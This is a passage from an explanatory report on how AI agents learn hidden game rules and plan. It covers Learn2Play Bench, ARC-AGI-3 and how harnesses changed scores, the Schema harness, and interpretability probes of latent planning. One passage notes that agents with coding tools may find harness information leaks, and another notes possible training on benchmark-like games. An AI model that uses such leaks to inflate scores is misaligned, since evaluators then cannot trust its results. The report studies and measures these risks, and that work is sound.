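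The agents rarely destroyed good notes, but they were slow to correct bad ones. Some of the delay was unavoidable because not every task reveals what has changed. GPT-6 Astra, one of the models tested, also judged whether the notes were correct, but ordinary programs scored the tasks.

### Games with hidden rules

Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Learn2Play Bench*, invented 20 text games whose rules a player can discover only by playing. Some of the rules are deliberately absurd. In an office game, stealing a colleague's lunch helps the player get promoted and working hard doesn't. Each agent played a game five times, or ten times if it was one of the five hardest, and repeated the whole series three times from scratch. They published the results in October 2026, with scores scaled so that 100 is roughly the best possible result:

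| Player | Best attempt | Average attempt | Improvement from early to late attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best student in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | 21.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.1 | 61.0 | 23.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76.2 | 56.1 | 23.8 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 72.5 | 51.1 | 25.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 68.5 | 50.2 | 17.1 |
| Average student | 43.6 | 31.2 | 10.4 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 34.0 | 22.3 | 9.2 |

The last column only compares late attempts with early ones, so the improvement it shows is not a gain in the earlier sense. But Li and colleagues also ran three of the models in a simpler harness, without memory of earlier attempts. In those runs, Kimi K3 improved by 0.3 points and Claude Opus 5 got worse by 5.1, so the later attempts were evidently not easier.

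In half of the games, the menus, characters or layouts change between attempts while the rule stays the same. To measure the effect of these changes, Li and colleagues also had agents play the same games without them. Claude Sonnet 5 improved by 4.9 points per attempt when the game repeated exactly, faster than any other model, but by only 2.2 when the details changed. Opus 5 improved by 4.1 points when the game repeated exactly and 3.5 when the details changed. Much of what Sonnet 5 learned apparently applied only to the exact version of the game it had played.

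In one of the games, for example, the player chooses dishes for a king with unknown tastes, from a different menu each time. In one run, GPT-5 Mini served the first dish on the menu at every banquet in three of its five attempts, although the king had both accepted and rejected dishes in that position. Kimi K3 compared the dishes the king had accepted, worked out that sourness didn't matter, then ruled out temperature and tested saltiness.

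### Raw histories and summaries

What should an agent carry over to its next attempt? Li and colleagues compared several answers using the same three models. These are the average scores:

| What the agent keeps | Kimi K3 | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 31.9 | 36.6 | 30.5 |
| Full records of earlier attempts | 48.0 | 48.2 | 37.3 |
| A prompt rewritten after each attempt (EvoTest) | 48.0 | 51.3 | 31.8 |
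| Short lessons from each attempt (Reflexion) | 40.4 | 48.8 | 34.4 |
| A bank of reasoning lessons (ReasoningBank) | 40.1 | 45.3 | 32.5 |
| Procedures taken from successful attempts (AWM) | 37.0 | 37.8 | 28.9 |

Full records gave normalised gains, by the earlier formula, of 24% for Kimi K3, 18% for Opus 5 and 10% for GPT-5 Mini. They worked well for all three models, though Opus 5 did slightly better with two other methods. Keeping only procedures from successes was nearly useless. In 2024, Monea and colleagues found the opposite, with small models learning best from their successes alone. Those models sorted messages and answered without reasoning first, whereas in a game with hidden rules a failure is often the best clue to the rules.

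Summaries can hurt performance when they turn thin evidence into a firm rule. In a game about combining gems, Opus 5 with the rewritten prompt had tried only once to fuse two valuable gems, jade and opal, and got worthless slag. The next prompt included a rule never to fuse valuable gems, even in combinations the model had not tried. Opus 5 stayed at 83 points out of a possible 791. A full record would have shown that the rule rested on a single failure, but keeping the record does not always prevent this mistake. In a different harness, which kept earlier attempts available, Opus 5 drew a similar conclusion from one failed fusion and then repeated a plan worth 426 points.

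### Students and agents

Li and colleagues recruited between 21 and 30 college students for each game, paid them, and offered extra rewards for the highest scores. They emphasise that the best students beat the best agents. However, the students' 84.3 in the table combines the best student's score in each of the 20 games, picked after the fact, so no single person achieved it. An agent's figure averages its three series. Opus 5 still came close, with 81.8 in the Claude Code harness, and the average student scored far below the leading models. But the students could not use AI tools or write code, while some agents wrote programs to work out the rules.

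They also suggest that people explore more than agents do. The top three students in each game repeated less of their previous attempt than agents did. After a drop in score, the students set a new personal best on the next attempt in 13 of 39 cases (33%), while agents did so in 52 of 238 (22%). This difference could easily be due to chance. Some agents in this comparison also had no memory of earlier attempts, so they could not have changed their strategy in response to a bad result.

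Some students explored less over time. In a game about predicting a machine's behaviour, one of the two top scorers ran 40 tests on the first attempt, 17 on each of the next two, then one, then none. The student may have been confident or bored, and we can't tell which from the scores alone. To compare learning fairly, a study would have to keep people motivated for as long as the models are tested.

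### Knowing a rule and using it

In Haunted Inn, the player assigns rooms to guests as they arrive and has to discover which arrangements are dangerous. Opus 5 correctly worked out and wrote down that an actor must not stay next to a scholar and that a guest with a lantern must not have the room with the mirror. But it then gave each new guest the first safe room available, and no safe room was left when the last actor arrived.

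Opus 5 already had the knowledge it needed, so the failure was in planning. It noticed this itself and decided to hold rooms back for difficult guests next time. Its score rose from 100 to 115, but the guests were also different, so the new plan may not be the reason. Huang and colleagues saw the same problem in office tasks, where agents with correct notes sometimes still failed to complete a request.

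A low gain can therefore mean that an agent didn't learn the rule or couldn't use it. A tester could tell the two apart by giving a fresh agent the complete rules at the start. If that agent still leaves the last guest without a safe room, more experience of the inn is unlikely to help.

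## How much depends on the software around the model

A harness can supply knowledge that a model lacks, as some of the Pokémon harnesses did, or delete something the model has just worked out. The clearest measurements of a harness's effect come from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle-like video games that the nonprofit ARC Prize launched in March 2026. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on these games with one harness and 99.9% with another.

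### A game without instructions

Each game shows a grid of 64 × 64 squares in up to 16 colours. The player can press a few keys, click on a square and sometimes undo a move, and the game pauses between moves. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) says the games have "no instructions, no rules, and no stated goals". The prompt tells the model little more than that it is playing a game and should try to win.

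ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) describes the game ls20, in which the player has to carry a symbol across a map to a place that shows a matching one. New players have to discover this goal, what each key does, and which markers rotate the symbol or change its colour. The player can run out of energy, and the stations that restore it work only once. On the fifth level, one of the markers moves, so the player has to reach it at the right moment.

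*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the benchmark's technical report, explains that the designers left out letters, numbers, familiar pictures and conventions such as green for "go". They also tried to make blind search useless, because a small neural network had won the 2025 preview competition by learning which actions changed the screen. The network took 255,964 actions to finish 18 levels. In the final games, random play should win a level at most once in 10,000 tries, although some opening levels are easier.

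### What counts as human performance

Nearly 500 members of the public tried candidate games at a centre in San Francisco. About ten people attempted each game, once each, and the designers kept a game only if at least two people finished every level. ARC Prize summarises this as humans solving 100% of the games, meaning that somebody solved each one. A typical person does much worse. In the records for the 25 public games, released with ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, players finished the whole game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%.

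The scoring compares the number of actions an agent takes on a level (a) with a human baseline (h):

level score = (h ÷ a)²

An agent that needs twice as many actions as the baseline therefore gets 25% for that level. Beating the baseline can earn up to 115%, which makes up for a weaker level elsewhere, but a whole game never scores more than 100%. An unfinished level scores zero, and later levels have more weight. Here is a made-up game with six levels:

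| Level | Human baseline | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight | Score × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 20 | 25 | 64% | 2 | 1.28 |
| 3 | 30 | 60 | 25% | 3 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 40 | 50 | 64% | 4 | 2.56 |
| 5 | 50 | 50 | 100% | 5 | 5.00 |
| 6 | 60 | Not finished | 0% | 6 | 0 |

The weights add up to 21, so the agent scores 10.59 ÷ 21, or about 50%. It lost 29 percentage points by failing the last level and the other 21 by wasting actions. Similar scores can come from very different play. An agent that finishes every level with twice the baseline's actions scores 25%, and one that plays as efficiently as the baseline but gets stuck on level 4 scores 29%.

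At launch, ARC Prize set the baseline h to the number of actions taken by the second-best player on each level. In April 2026, it switched to the median number of actions among players who completed the level, partly because a lucky early choice could decide who came second. The September analysis of Astra also uses the median. The switch raised scores by only about half a percentage point, so it can't explain the later results.

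Even the median leaves out everyone who didn't finish. One critic, in *momom2's shortform*, calls the launch comparison of 100% for humans with less than 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", because the designers selected games that some people could finish and then measured only the people who finished. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. The critic is right that 100% was not the average person's score, but a gap between 48% and less than 1% would still have been very large.

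### From below 1% to almost 100%

The four frontier models that ARC Prize tested at launch had overall scores between 0.1% and 0.5%. ARC Prize stops an agent once it has used five times the baseline's actions on a level, so it scores at least 4% on any level it finishes. The low overall scores therefore mean the models finished little beyond some of the opening levels.

Scores had changed little by May. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in early July, and two weeks later Claude Opus 5 set a record of 30.2%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). Astra's two scores followed in September.

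Other companies caught up within weeks. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Gemini 4 Argon at 97.5% in October, followed in November by Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and GPT-6.2 at 100%. The list does not give the harness for each score. Its figure for GPT-6 comes from the more helpful harness, so the later scores may not be comparable with those from the spring.

Many other models are still far behind, and a high score on ARC-AGI-2, the previous benchmark in the series, doesn't guarantee a high score on ARC-AGI-3. In November, Inkling 2 Small solved 81.7% of ARC-AGI-2 but scored 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC-AGI-2 supplies worked examples of each hidden rule, while in ARC-AGI-3 the player has to produce the evidence.

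Part of the rise could come from training on similar games. The technical report suggests that this happened with the two earlier benchmarks, whose puzzles use numbers to represent colours. Gemini 3 Deep Think used the right colour for each number in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither the colours nor the benchmark. ARC Prize tests commercial models on 55 unpublished games, but a lab could still generate thousands of similar ones. ARC Prize's analysis of Astra doesn't rule this out. Such training is unlikely to explain the whole rise, because Astra also did well on DiG-bench, a set of text games released only weeks before the model.

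### What each harness keeps

In July, OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8%. The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again on each turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also cut off the oldest part. A grid has 4,096 squares, so 175,000 characters can hold about 42 grids at one character per square.

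Suppose the model concludes in ls20 that an energy station works only once. If it writes this in its notes, it can read it on the next turn. Its private reasoning isn't kept between turns, so if the conclusion appears only there, the model may walk back to the empty station.

OpenAI changed two settings. One kept the model's private reasoning from turn to turn, and the other, called compaction, summarised old material when the context filled up. With both on, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much. OpenAI has an interest in showing that its model can beat its official score, but ARC Prize then found an even larger effect with Astra.

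ARC Prize now uses two harnesses. The Standard harness has the same simple interface for every company's models, and the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own features for managing context, which for Astra are preserved reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores and costs for the 55 unpublished games, with the costs rounded here to the nearest thousand dollars:

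| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

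Oddly, Astra did twice as well in the Standard harness with no reasoning as with low effort, and ARC Prize does not explain why. With private reasoning turned off, the model may reason in the visible reply, which the harness keeps. At low effort, it may reason a little in private, lose that reasoning and write less detailed notes. Comparing the notes from the two runs would be an easy check. Chance may also explain some of the difference, since ARC Prize runs each test only once.

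With the Provider Adapter, reasoning effort hardly mattered. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning in this harness than with maximum reasoning in the other. If private reasoning was really off, the adapter had none to preserve, so preserving it can't explain the rise from 35.2% to 96.7%. The most likely cause is that the adapter kept a fuller record of the conversation and summarised it well. Runs with only one of these two features would show how much each contributes.

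Astra worked out the rules itself in both harnesses, since neither contains any knowledge of the games. The extra 37 points therefore did not come from the kind of help that Jev's developer wrote into its list of options. In the Standard harness, Astra apparently often failed to write down what it would need later, a weakness that already worried defenders of learning through notes.

### Fewer actions than people

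At maximum effort with the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to stay more efficient even after models learned to finish the games. The baseline covers only people who completed the level, so Astra beat the typical successful player, which is harder than beating the typical tester.

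Counting actions is a sensible way to measure how much experience a player needed, but a poor way to measure how much work the player did with it. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can think for any length of time between them. Astra's run cost about $315 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

In its notes on one game, Astra invented a shorthand for the moving parts and wrote "retract10 to2" for one step of a plan. Its notes also recorded where objects were, which rules it had found and which plans were unfinished.

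### Beliefs written as programs

The harness in *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) requires much stricter notes, in the form of a program that predicts the next screen from the current screen and an action. After the model writes the program, the harness replays every move so far and lists the wrong predictions so that the model can revise it. Once the program predicts all those moves correctly, the model can use it to search for a plan without using any actions in the game. While the plan runs, the harness compares each prediction with what happens and cancels the rest of the plan at the first mismatch.

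On the third level of ls20, for example, the program might predict that an orange symbol will stay orange when it reaches a marker. The symbol turns blue instead, so the harness stops the plan. The model adds a rule about the marker, checks that the new program still explains all the earlier moves, and plans again. An ordinary replanner might only look for another route, without correcting the program.

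Zeng and colleagues compared Schema with Claude Code and Codex, which already let a model keep notes and run code. These are the scores on the 25 public games:

| Model | Claude Code or Codex | Schema |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 58.7% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum effort | 62.3% | 96.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high effort | 57.4% | 91.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.4% | 86.1% |

In the official minimal harness, the same models scored between 1.2% and 20.2%. Tools therefore helped a great deal, and organising their use around a tested program added a gain of about the same size. But anyone designing a harness can study the public games first, so ARC Prize keeps public scores off its official leaderboard. It has also released a program that wins every public game by replaying human moves.

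Zeng and colleagues tested which parts of the system mattered by removing or replacing them one at a time and running Opus 4.8 on ten of the hardest games. The full system scored 72.9%. It scored 62.3% without the check against history, 59.2% without the planning tools, 58.8% with prose in place of the program, and 52.4% when plans no longer stopped at a wrong prediction. Ten games are too few to rank the middle three scores reliably, but all the losses are large.

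Noticing that a plan had gone wrong seems to have mattered at least as much as writing beliefs in code. On the second level of ls20, the version that didn't stop when a prediction failed assumed that energy stations could be reused. It carried on for 42 moves after its first wrong prediction, went back to a used station and ran out of energy.

Accurate beliefs were not enough either. On the fifth level, the version without planning tools had a program that correctly reproduced all 252 moves it was checked against. It still took 233 actions, compared with 65 for the full system, because the model worked out the route itself. Opus 5 had a similar problem in Haunted Inn, where it had the rules right but still ran out of safe rooms.

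A program that fits the whole history can still be wrong about anything the agent hasn't tried. *OPINE-World* (2026), which describes a similar system, acknowledges that replaying past moves doesn't guarantee the program is right about objects the agent has never visited. Its tests used only games in which the same action in the same state always has the same result. If actions sometimes fail at random, a wrong prediction may be due to chance, and a model that rewrites its program after each one will fit the program to noise.

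Agents with coding tools also risk finding information they aren't supposed to have. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) describes an earlier system that also tests a program against past observations. Previous versions of its harness leaked information, and Rodionov had to close the leaks before the scores could be much evidence of discovery.

Newer models may need less of this structure supplied to them. ARC Prize also ran Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that let it write and run code. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a route finder, then programs for combat and for predicting patrols, and finally one that compared its predictions with what it saw. Astra thus wrote for itself much of what Schema prescribes.

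### Hidden rules in other games

DiG-bench is a better test of whether Schema works on games its designers did not have in mind. Its games show short strings of letters, numbers and symbols, and the player has to discover the rules and how to win. In one, the player submits strings and learns whether each fits a hidden rule, much as in Wason's number task. The player then has to classify new strings and loses a life for each mistake.

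Zeng and colleagues ran Astra on the 21 public games:

| Reasoning effort | Games won, basic harness | Games won, Schema |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 11 | 19 |
| High | 16 | 20 |
| Maximum | 19 | 21 |

At medium effort, Schema also cut lives lost from 96 to 34. In one game, it tried strings with different letter orders and counts until it found the rule, which the basic harness missed. Across all three effort settings, it cost about $3.40 per completed level, compared with $4.00 for the basic harness, so the improvement did not come from spending more.

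Schema's lead shrank from eight games to two as reasoning effort increased. A strong model that thinks for long enough can apparently do most of this work without the extra structure. But the maximum score is 21 games, so these results can't show whether a larger gap would remain on harder games.

A much longer game suggests that it might. MazeBench has 256 connected rooms and 100 gems to collect. After 20,673 actions, Astra had 30 gems with Schema and 23 with Codex, at a similar token cost. Schema's program contained a rule about sliding on ice that the model had discovered around action 2,600. Roughly 25,000 actions later, it used that rule to plan 38 moves through a new ice maze, and every prediction was right. By then the harness had compacted the context at least 20 times. These are single long runs, so the size of the lead is uncertain, but the ice maze shows a lesson carrying over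 to a new problem.

### Which system a claim is about

ARC Prize originally wanted its official scores to measure the model alone, because a clever harness (the software around the model) may reflect the intelligence of whoever built it. ARC Prize's main evidence for this position came from a harness built at Duke University by researchers who had seen only three of the games. On a version of a fourth game, this harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%. On a fifth, bp35, the model scored 0% with or without the harness.

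The technical report concludes that such gains do not carry over to unseen games. Its example only partly supports this, because the researchers hadn't seen the game with the 97.1% score either. Only 2 of 14 people finished bp35, so that game is hard for humans too. A safer conclusion is that a harness can help enormously on some new games and not at all on others. General-purpose tools did not guarantee success either. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists OpenClaw, a harness with memory and code execution, at 5.2% on the public games in May.

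OpenAI objected that no benchmark tests a model alone. It trains and deploys its models with access to their earlier reasoning, so a harness that deletes the reasoning tests them under conditions they weren't built for. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet largely accepted this objection. He still rules out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but allows general settings available to every customer. He concedes that this creates "a potential parity issue" between companies, but thinks this is acceptable if they report their settings and costs.

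The Decoder's headline compares Sol's 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%, but Sol's score was on the public games and Opus 5's was on the unpublished ones. ARC Prize's own documents disagree about which set is harder, so these figures can't establish which model was better. TNW corrects a similar mismatch in its own earlier coverage, which had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% to Sol's 7.8%, which is still a large improvement in two months.

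A model can't learn from experience in context if it remembers nothing from earlier moves, so claims about such learning only apply to models with some kind of memory. The Provider Adapter seems the fairer choice for comparisons with people, who also remember what they were thinking a moment ago. Results from Schema or PRO-LONG are less suited to those comparisons because they measure a model with tools, while ARC Prize's human testers had no scratch pad or code interpreter. But they are often more useful to somebody deciding whether to put an agent to work.

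Nobody outside the company can read the reasoning that the adapter preserves, so outside researchers can see that the model plays better but not whether it wrote down a rule before using it. They can check this in the Standard harness.

### What the games leave out

ARC Prize does not treat Astra's score as proof of general intelligence. It describes the benchmark as tightly bounded, with deterministic rules and fixed goals, and says the games lack the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. It is now considering how to test open-ended innovation and AI systems that improve themselves.

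The deterministic rules seriously limit how well the games can test planning. A move that has worked once will work again in the same situation, so a player never has to weigh the chance that it will fail. Some games have an undo button, and the human testers could restart a level at any time. A wrong guess therefore usually wastes only a few actions, and an agent can score 100% by guessing well and recovering quickly, without preparing for two possibilities at once.

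## What a model's internal activity shows

A model's written reasoning may be private, and even when it isn't, it may not show how the model reached its answer. If the model's weights are public, researchers can examine its internal activity instead. Each layer of the network computes a long list of numbers for each token, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. If the model has already chosen a word it will write later, the activations should contain some information about that word.

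The easiest way to find such a trace is to train a probe, a small program that predicts the later word from the activations. But a probe can succeed even when the model isn't planning. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict the model's output many steps ahead, although counting in twos takes no planning.

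They therefore want researchers to alter the activity and see what changes in the text. In *forward planning*, a representation of a later word causes the model to write that word. In *backward planning*, the representation also causes the model to write earlier words that lead up to the later one. Suppose a model has read "The capital of Texas" and already represents "Austin". If suppressing that representation stops the model from writing "Austin", the model is planning forward. It probably isn't planning backward, because it would write "is" next whatever the capital was.

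### Rabbits and rhymes

Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (Transformer Circuits Thread, March 2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet. Given the first line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers used a second network to break the model's activations down into features, which are patterns that each tend to respond to one concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

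When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model tended to end the line on "habit" instead and changed the words leading up to it. They then injected features for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. For example, a poem about rain continued with "And all the world is wet and green", which makes sense but doesn't rhyme with "fall", the last word of the previous line.

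This is good evidence of both forward and backward planning. The suppression matters more than the injection because it shows that the model was using a target of its own, and not just that it can write towards one supplied by someone else. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their tools may have missed the others, or the model may not always plan.

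Other researchers can't repeat the experiment on a closed model, so several groups have turned to open ones. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested 14 models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each of the three families, a probe at the line break predicted the coming rhyme well. They also replaced the activations at the line break with those from a couplet that needed a different rhyme, such as one whose first line ended in "fear" instead of "fright". After the replacement, 67% of Gemma-3-27B's new lines fit the replacement rhyme, compared with 0% to 7% for the other 13 models.

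Most of these models apparently go back to the last word of the first line when they produce the rhyme. The line break contains information about the rhyme, but they hardly use it. The experiment had only five pairs of couplets, but the gap between what the line break contains and what the models use is large enough to show that a successful probe is poor evidence of a plan.

### An accountant and an article

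Hanna and Ameisen looked for planning over a much shorter distance in five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. One of their prompts was "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural continuation is "an accountant", and a model can reliably produce "an" rather than "a" only if it already represents some information about the noun.

All five models usually wrote "a" where it was correct, but the two smallest also wrote "a" every time "an" was correct. The middle two did better, and the 14-billion model got more than 80% of the "an" cases right. Where models succeeded, features for words like "accountant" were active before they wrote the article. Setting these features to zero made "an" less likely. In cases the model had got wrong, multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely, while boosting random features didn't help.

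Two other explanations don't involve planning. First, the "accountant" features might directly make "an" more likely because the two words so often occur together. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen boosted the features again while holding all the other features fixed. The effect was much weaker, so most of it must have passed through those other features. Second, the model might treat "an accountant" as a single unit. This explanation is less plausible for another of their tasks, in which five dogs become one and the model has to write "there is 1" instead of "there are 1". Smaller models could often work out the number but still chose the wrong verb.

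The same models planned much less over a whole line of verse. The largest rhymed about 60% of its couplets. When the researchers altered the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the larger models switched to the new rhyme up to about 40% of the time. But the words before the rhyme led up to the new rhyme no better than the original words did, so the models planned forward but showed little sign of planning backward.

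Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *What's the plan?*, reporting planning in all 23 open models they tested, including some with only one billion parameters. For example, to steer a model from "eye" to "heart", they calculated the average difference between its activations on questions about each, and added it at the question mark. The models then used "a" more often and "an" less often, before reaching the noun.

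The two studies' results conflict less than they seem to. Maar and colleagues count a shift in the right direction as a success, while Hanna and Ameisen's smallest models fail because they never write "an". The steering is also less precise, because the average difference includes everything that distinguishes the two sets of questions and may push towards an article without involving the noun. For rhymes, most of the 23 models responded strongly only when the researchers steered at the last word of the first line. Steering there may only change which word the model rhymes with.

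### Plans that settle late

A model's planning may also look weaker than it is if researchers measure it early in an answer. Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, argue that a prompt written by a person is slightly unfamiliar to a model, since models don't write quite as people do. This makes it less certain which continuation fits, so the model relies more on what was typical in training. As its own output accumulates, the context becomes more familiar and its plan stops shifting. Activations from early in the answer would then predict later words badly because the plan has since changed.

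In a February 2026 paper, researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B to guess the heights of random British adults. Each model wrote 69 lists of 60 guesses, and the researchers tried to predict the guesses from earlier activations. Predictions got much worse the further ahead they looked. But predictions made eight tokens ahead, or about three guesses, improved as the list grew. Late in the lists, the activations accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in Llama's guesses and almost all of it in Qwen's.

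This could happen without any planning. The models always wrote their most likely next token, which often leads to repetition, and a repetitive list is easy to predict. The prompt asked for random individuals, but that doesn't guarantee varied guesses. Each analysis also had only 69 lists but thousands of activation values, which makes a close fit easier to find. Nobody altered the activations to see whether the guesses changed.

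The second experiment has a correct answer to compare with. The models saw 64 random numbers from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 and had to continue the list. They then started again with only their own 64 numbers as examples. If the account is right, the first new number should be closer to the true average the second time. These are Llama's averages over 100 runs:

| True average | First number after real samples | First number after its own samples |
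|---|---|---|
| 50 | 43.7 | 49.2 |
| 30 | 29.4 | 33.7 |
| 10 | −1.9 | 9.4 |
| 0 | −9.6 | −2.7 |
| −10 | −14.5 | −14.3 |
| −30 | −31.8 | −34.3 |
| −50 | −47.7 | −49.8 |

Llama clearly improved at 50, 10 and 0, but it got worse at 30 and −30. For Qwen, none of the seven differences was statistically significant. These results only weakly support the idea, though it is reasonable and a good reason not to measure planning only at the end of a prompt. A more direct test would fill the context with the same amount of another model's output and check whether planning improves just as much.

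### A map the model doesn't use

Also in February 2026, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, tested whether models can use what they have learned about a small invented world. The world is a set of unrelated words arranged in a grid or a line. The model never sees the arrangement, only a long walk that moves from each word to one of its neighbours. Here is a smaller, made-up grid of the same kind:

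| | | |
|---|---|---|
| lamp | fish | road |
| milk | tree | coin |
| boat | hand | snow |

A walk might begin "lamp, fish, tree, milk, boat, hand". After enough steps, a reader could draw the grid. The model then sees examples of a rule, such as lamp → boat and fish → hand, and has to complete road → ?. The answer is "snow", which is two squares below "road". The two words are never next to each other in the walk, so the model can't answer by repeating a pair it has seen.

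The researchers tested three Gemma-3 models and OLMo-2-13B on grids and lines of 16 and 25 words. As the walk went on, the activations for neighbouring words generally became more alike, and distances between activations came to match distances in the grid, forming a kind of map.

The models made little use of their maps. When the walk was part of their own unfinished reply, they reliably continued with a neighbouring word. When the same kind of walk was in the user's message, a few formatting tokens came between the walk and the answer, and the models struggled, although their maps were just as accurate. They also did badly on the rules. On the 16-word grid, they got about 40% right when the answer was one or two squares down. For one square down, picking a random neighbour from the walk would get 33%.

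Lepori and colleagues call a representation *inert* if it is present but doesn't affect the response. To check whether the rules were too hard, they gave the models the coordinates of every word. Accuracy rose substantially, to over 75% for some models on the smaller grid. The map was also less distinct in the activations for the example words than in those for the walk, so it apparently didn't carry over well to the new task.

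But the researchers didn't alter the map to see whether the answers changed, so they haven't shown that it had no effect on them. They measured the map by averaging over many words, and a map can be right on average but too imprecise to identify the word exactly two squares down.

The researchers also tested four reasoning models: GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Some did much better on lines, but accuracy fell sharply on grids. Both Gemini models applied the rules almost perfectly when they had the coordinates, so their difficulty was either working out the grid from the walk or using it afterwards. The models are closed, so the researchers couldn't check the activations to find out which. Opus 5's trouble at the Haunted Inn was different, because it had already written its rules down in words.

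These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and GPT-6 Astra has since worked out the rules of unfamiliar games and used them to win. So the finding is better evidence that a model can form a map without being able to use it than of a lasting limit on what models can do.

### Routes not taken

None of this shows whether a model considers more than one possible future. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. The researchers trained small models to find paths through networks of numbered points, where each puzzle had two correct paths and a decoy. When a model took one correct path, they measured how much information its activations before the answer had shared with the other correct path and with the decoy. On short puzzles, the activations shared 7.6 times as much information with the unused correct path as with the decoy. On longer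 puzzles, which the models often got wrong, the ratio was only 1.45.

So the models retained something about a second solution, but the researchers didn't test whether they used it. Larger general-purpose models are harder to assess. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) gave Gemma-4-31B a choice between two branches and trained a probe to identify a point on the branch the model hadn't chosen. The probe was right on both versions of a puzzle in 2% of 293 pairs, about the same as guessing. A simple program that used features of the prompt and the model's choice was right on both in 19.5%.

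This result does not show that Gemma ignored the other branch. Sion later found that the probe represented the candidates too crudely to recover even some labels printed in the prompt. A follow-up with a better probe scored 52%, against 50% for chance. An earlier design could have given a false positive, because the point to identify always had the smallest reward in the prompt and a probe could have found it without any information about paths.

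### From a planned word to an unseen event

Choosing "rabbit" before writing the line is planning, but it doesn't prepare the model for an event it hasn't observed. The word it must rhyme with is already in its context, and the model itself generates the rest of the line. Nothing outside the model can make "rabbit" unavailable partway through, as a closed bridge can block a traveller's route. The path puzzles have alternatives, but the prompt lists every connection, and both correct paths always work.

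Information about the more distant future doesn't prove that a model is planning either. *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (2026) reports that activations partway through a model's reasoning can predict how likely it is to behave in a certain way later. The activations could reflect a plan, or just a tendency toward behavior the model hasn't prepared for.

The negative results also have limited scope. A reasoning model can write "if the bridge is closed, take the other road" in its working and read it again later, so it doesn't need to hold the whole plan in its activations. The largest model Hanna and Ameisen studied had 14 billion parameters, and its difficulty planning a line of verse in advance is weak evidence about what a much larger model can do with thousands of words of working.

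The same method could test for contingency planning directly. Researchers could give an open model the bridge problem, find the features that represent a closed bridge, and suppress them just before the model writes its plan. If the check and the alternative route disappear while the rest of the plan stays sensible, the model was using the possibility of a closed bridge to plan. If the check and the alternative route remain, the model may be repeating a common pattern in plans, or the researchers may have suppressed the wrong features.

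## A worked test, and which results would change minds

A test that uses only a model's inputs and outputs works even if the model's weights are private, unlike experiments on its internal activity. One such test can cover both learning and planning, as long as the test worlds are new to the model.

### Worlds made for the test

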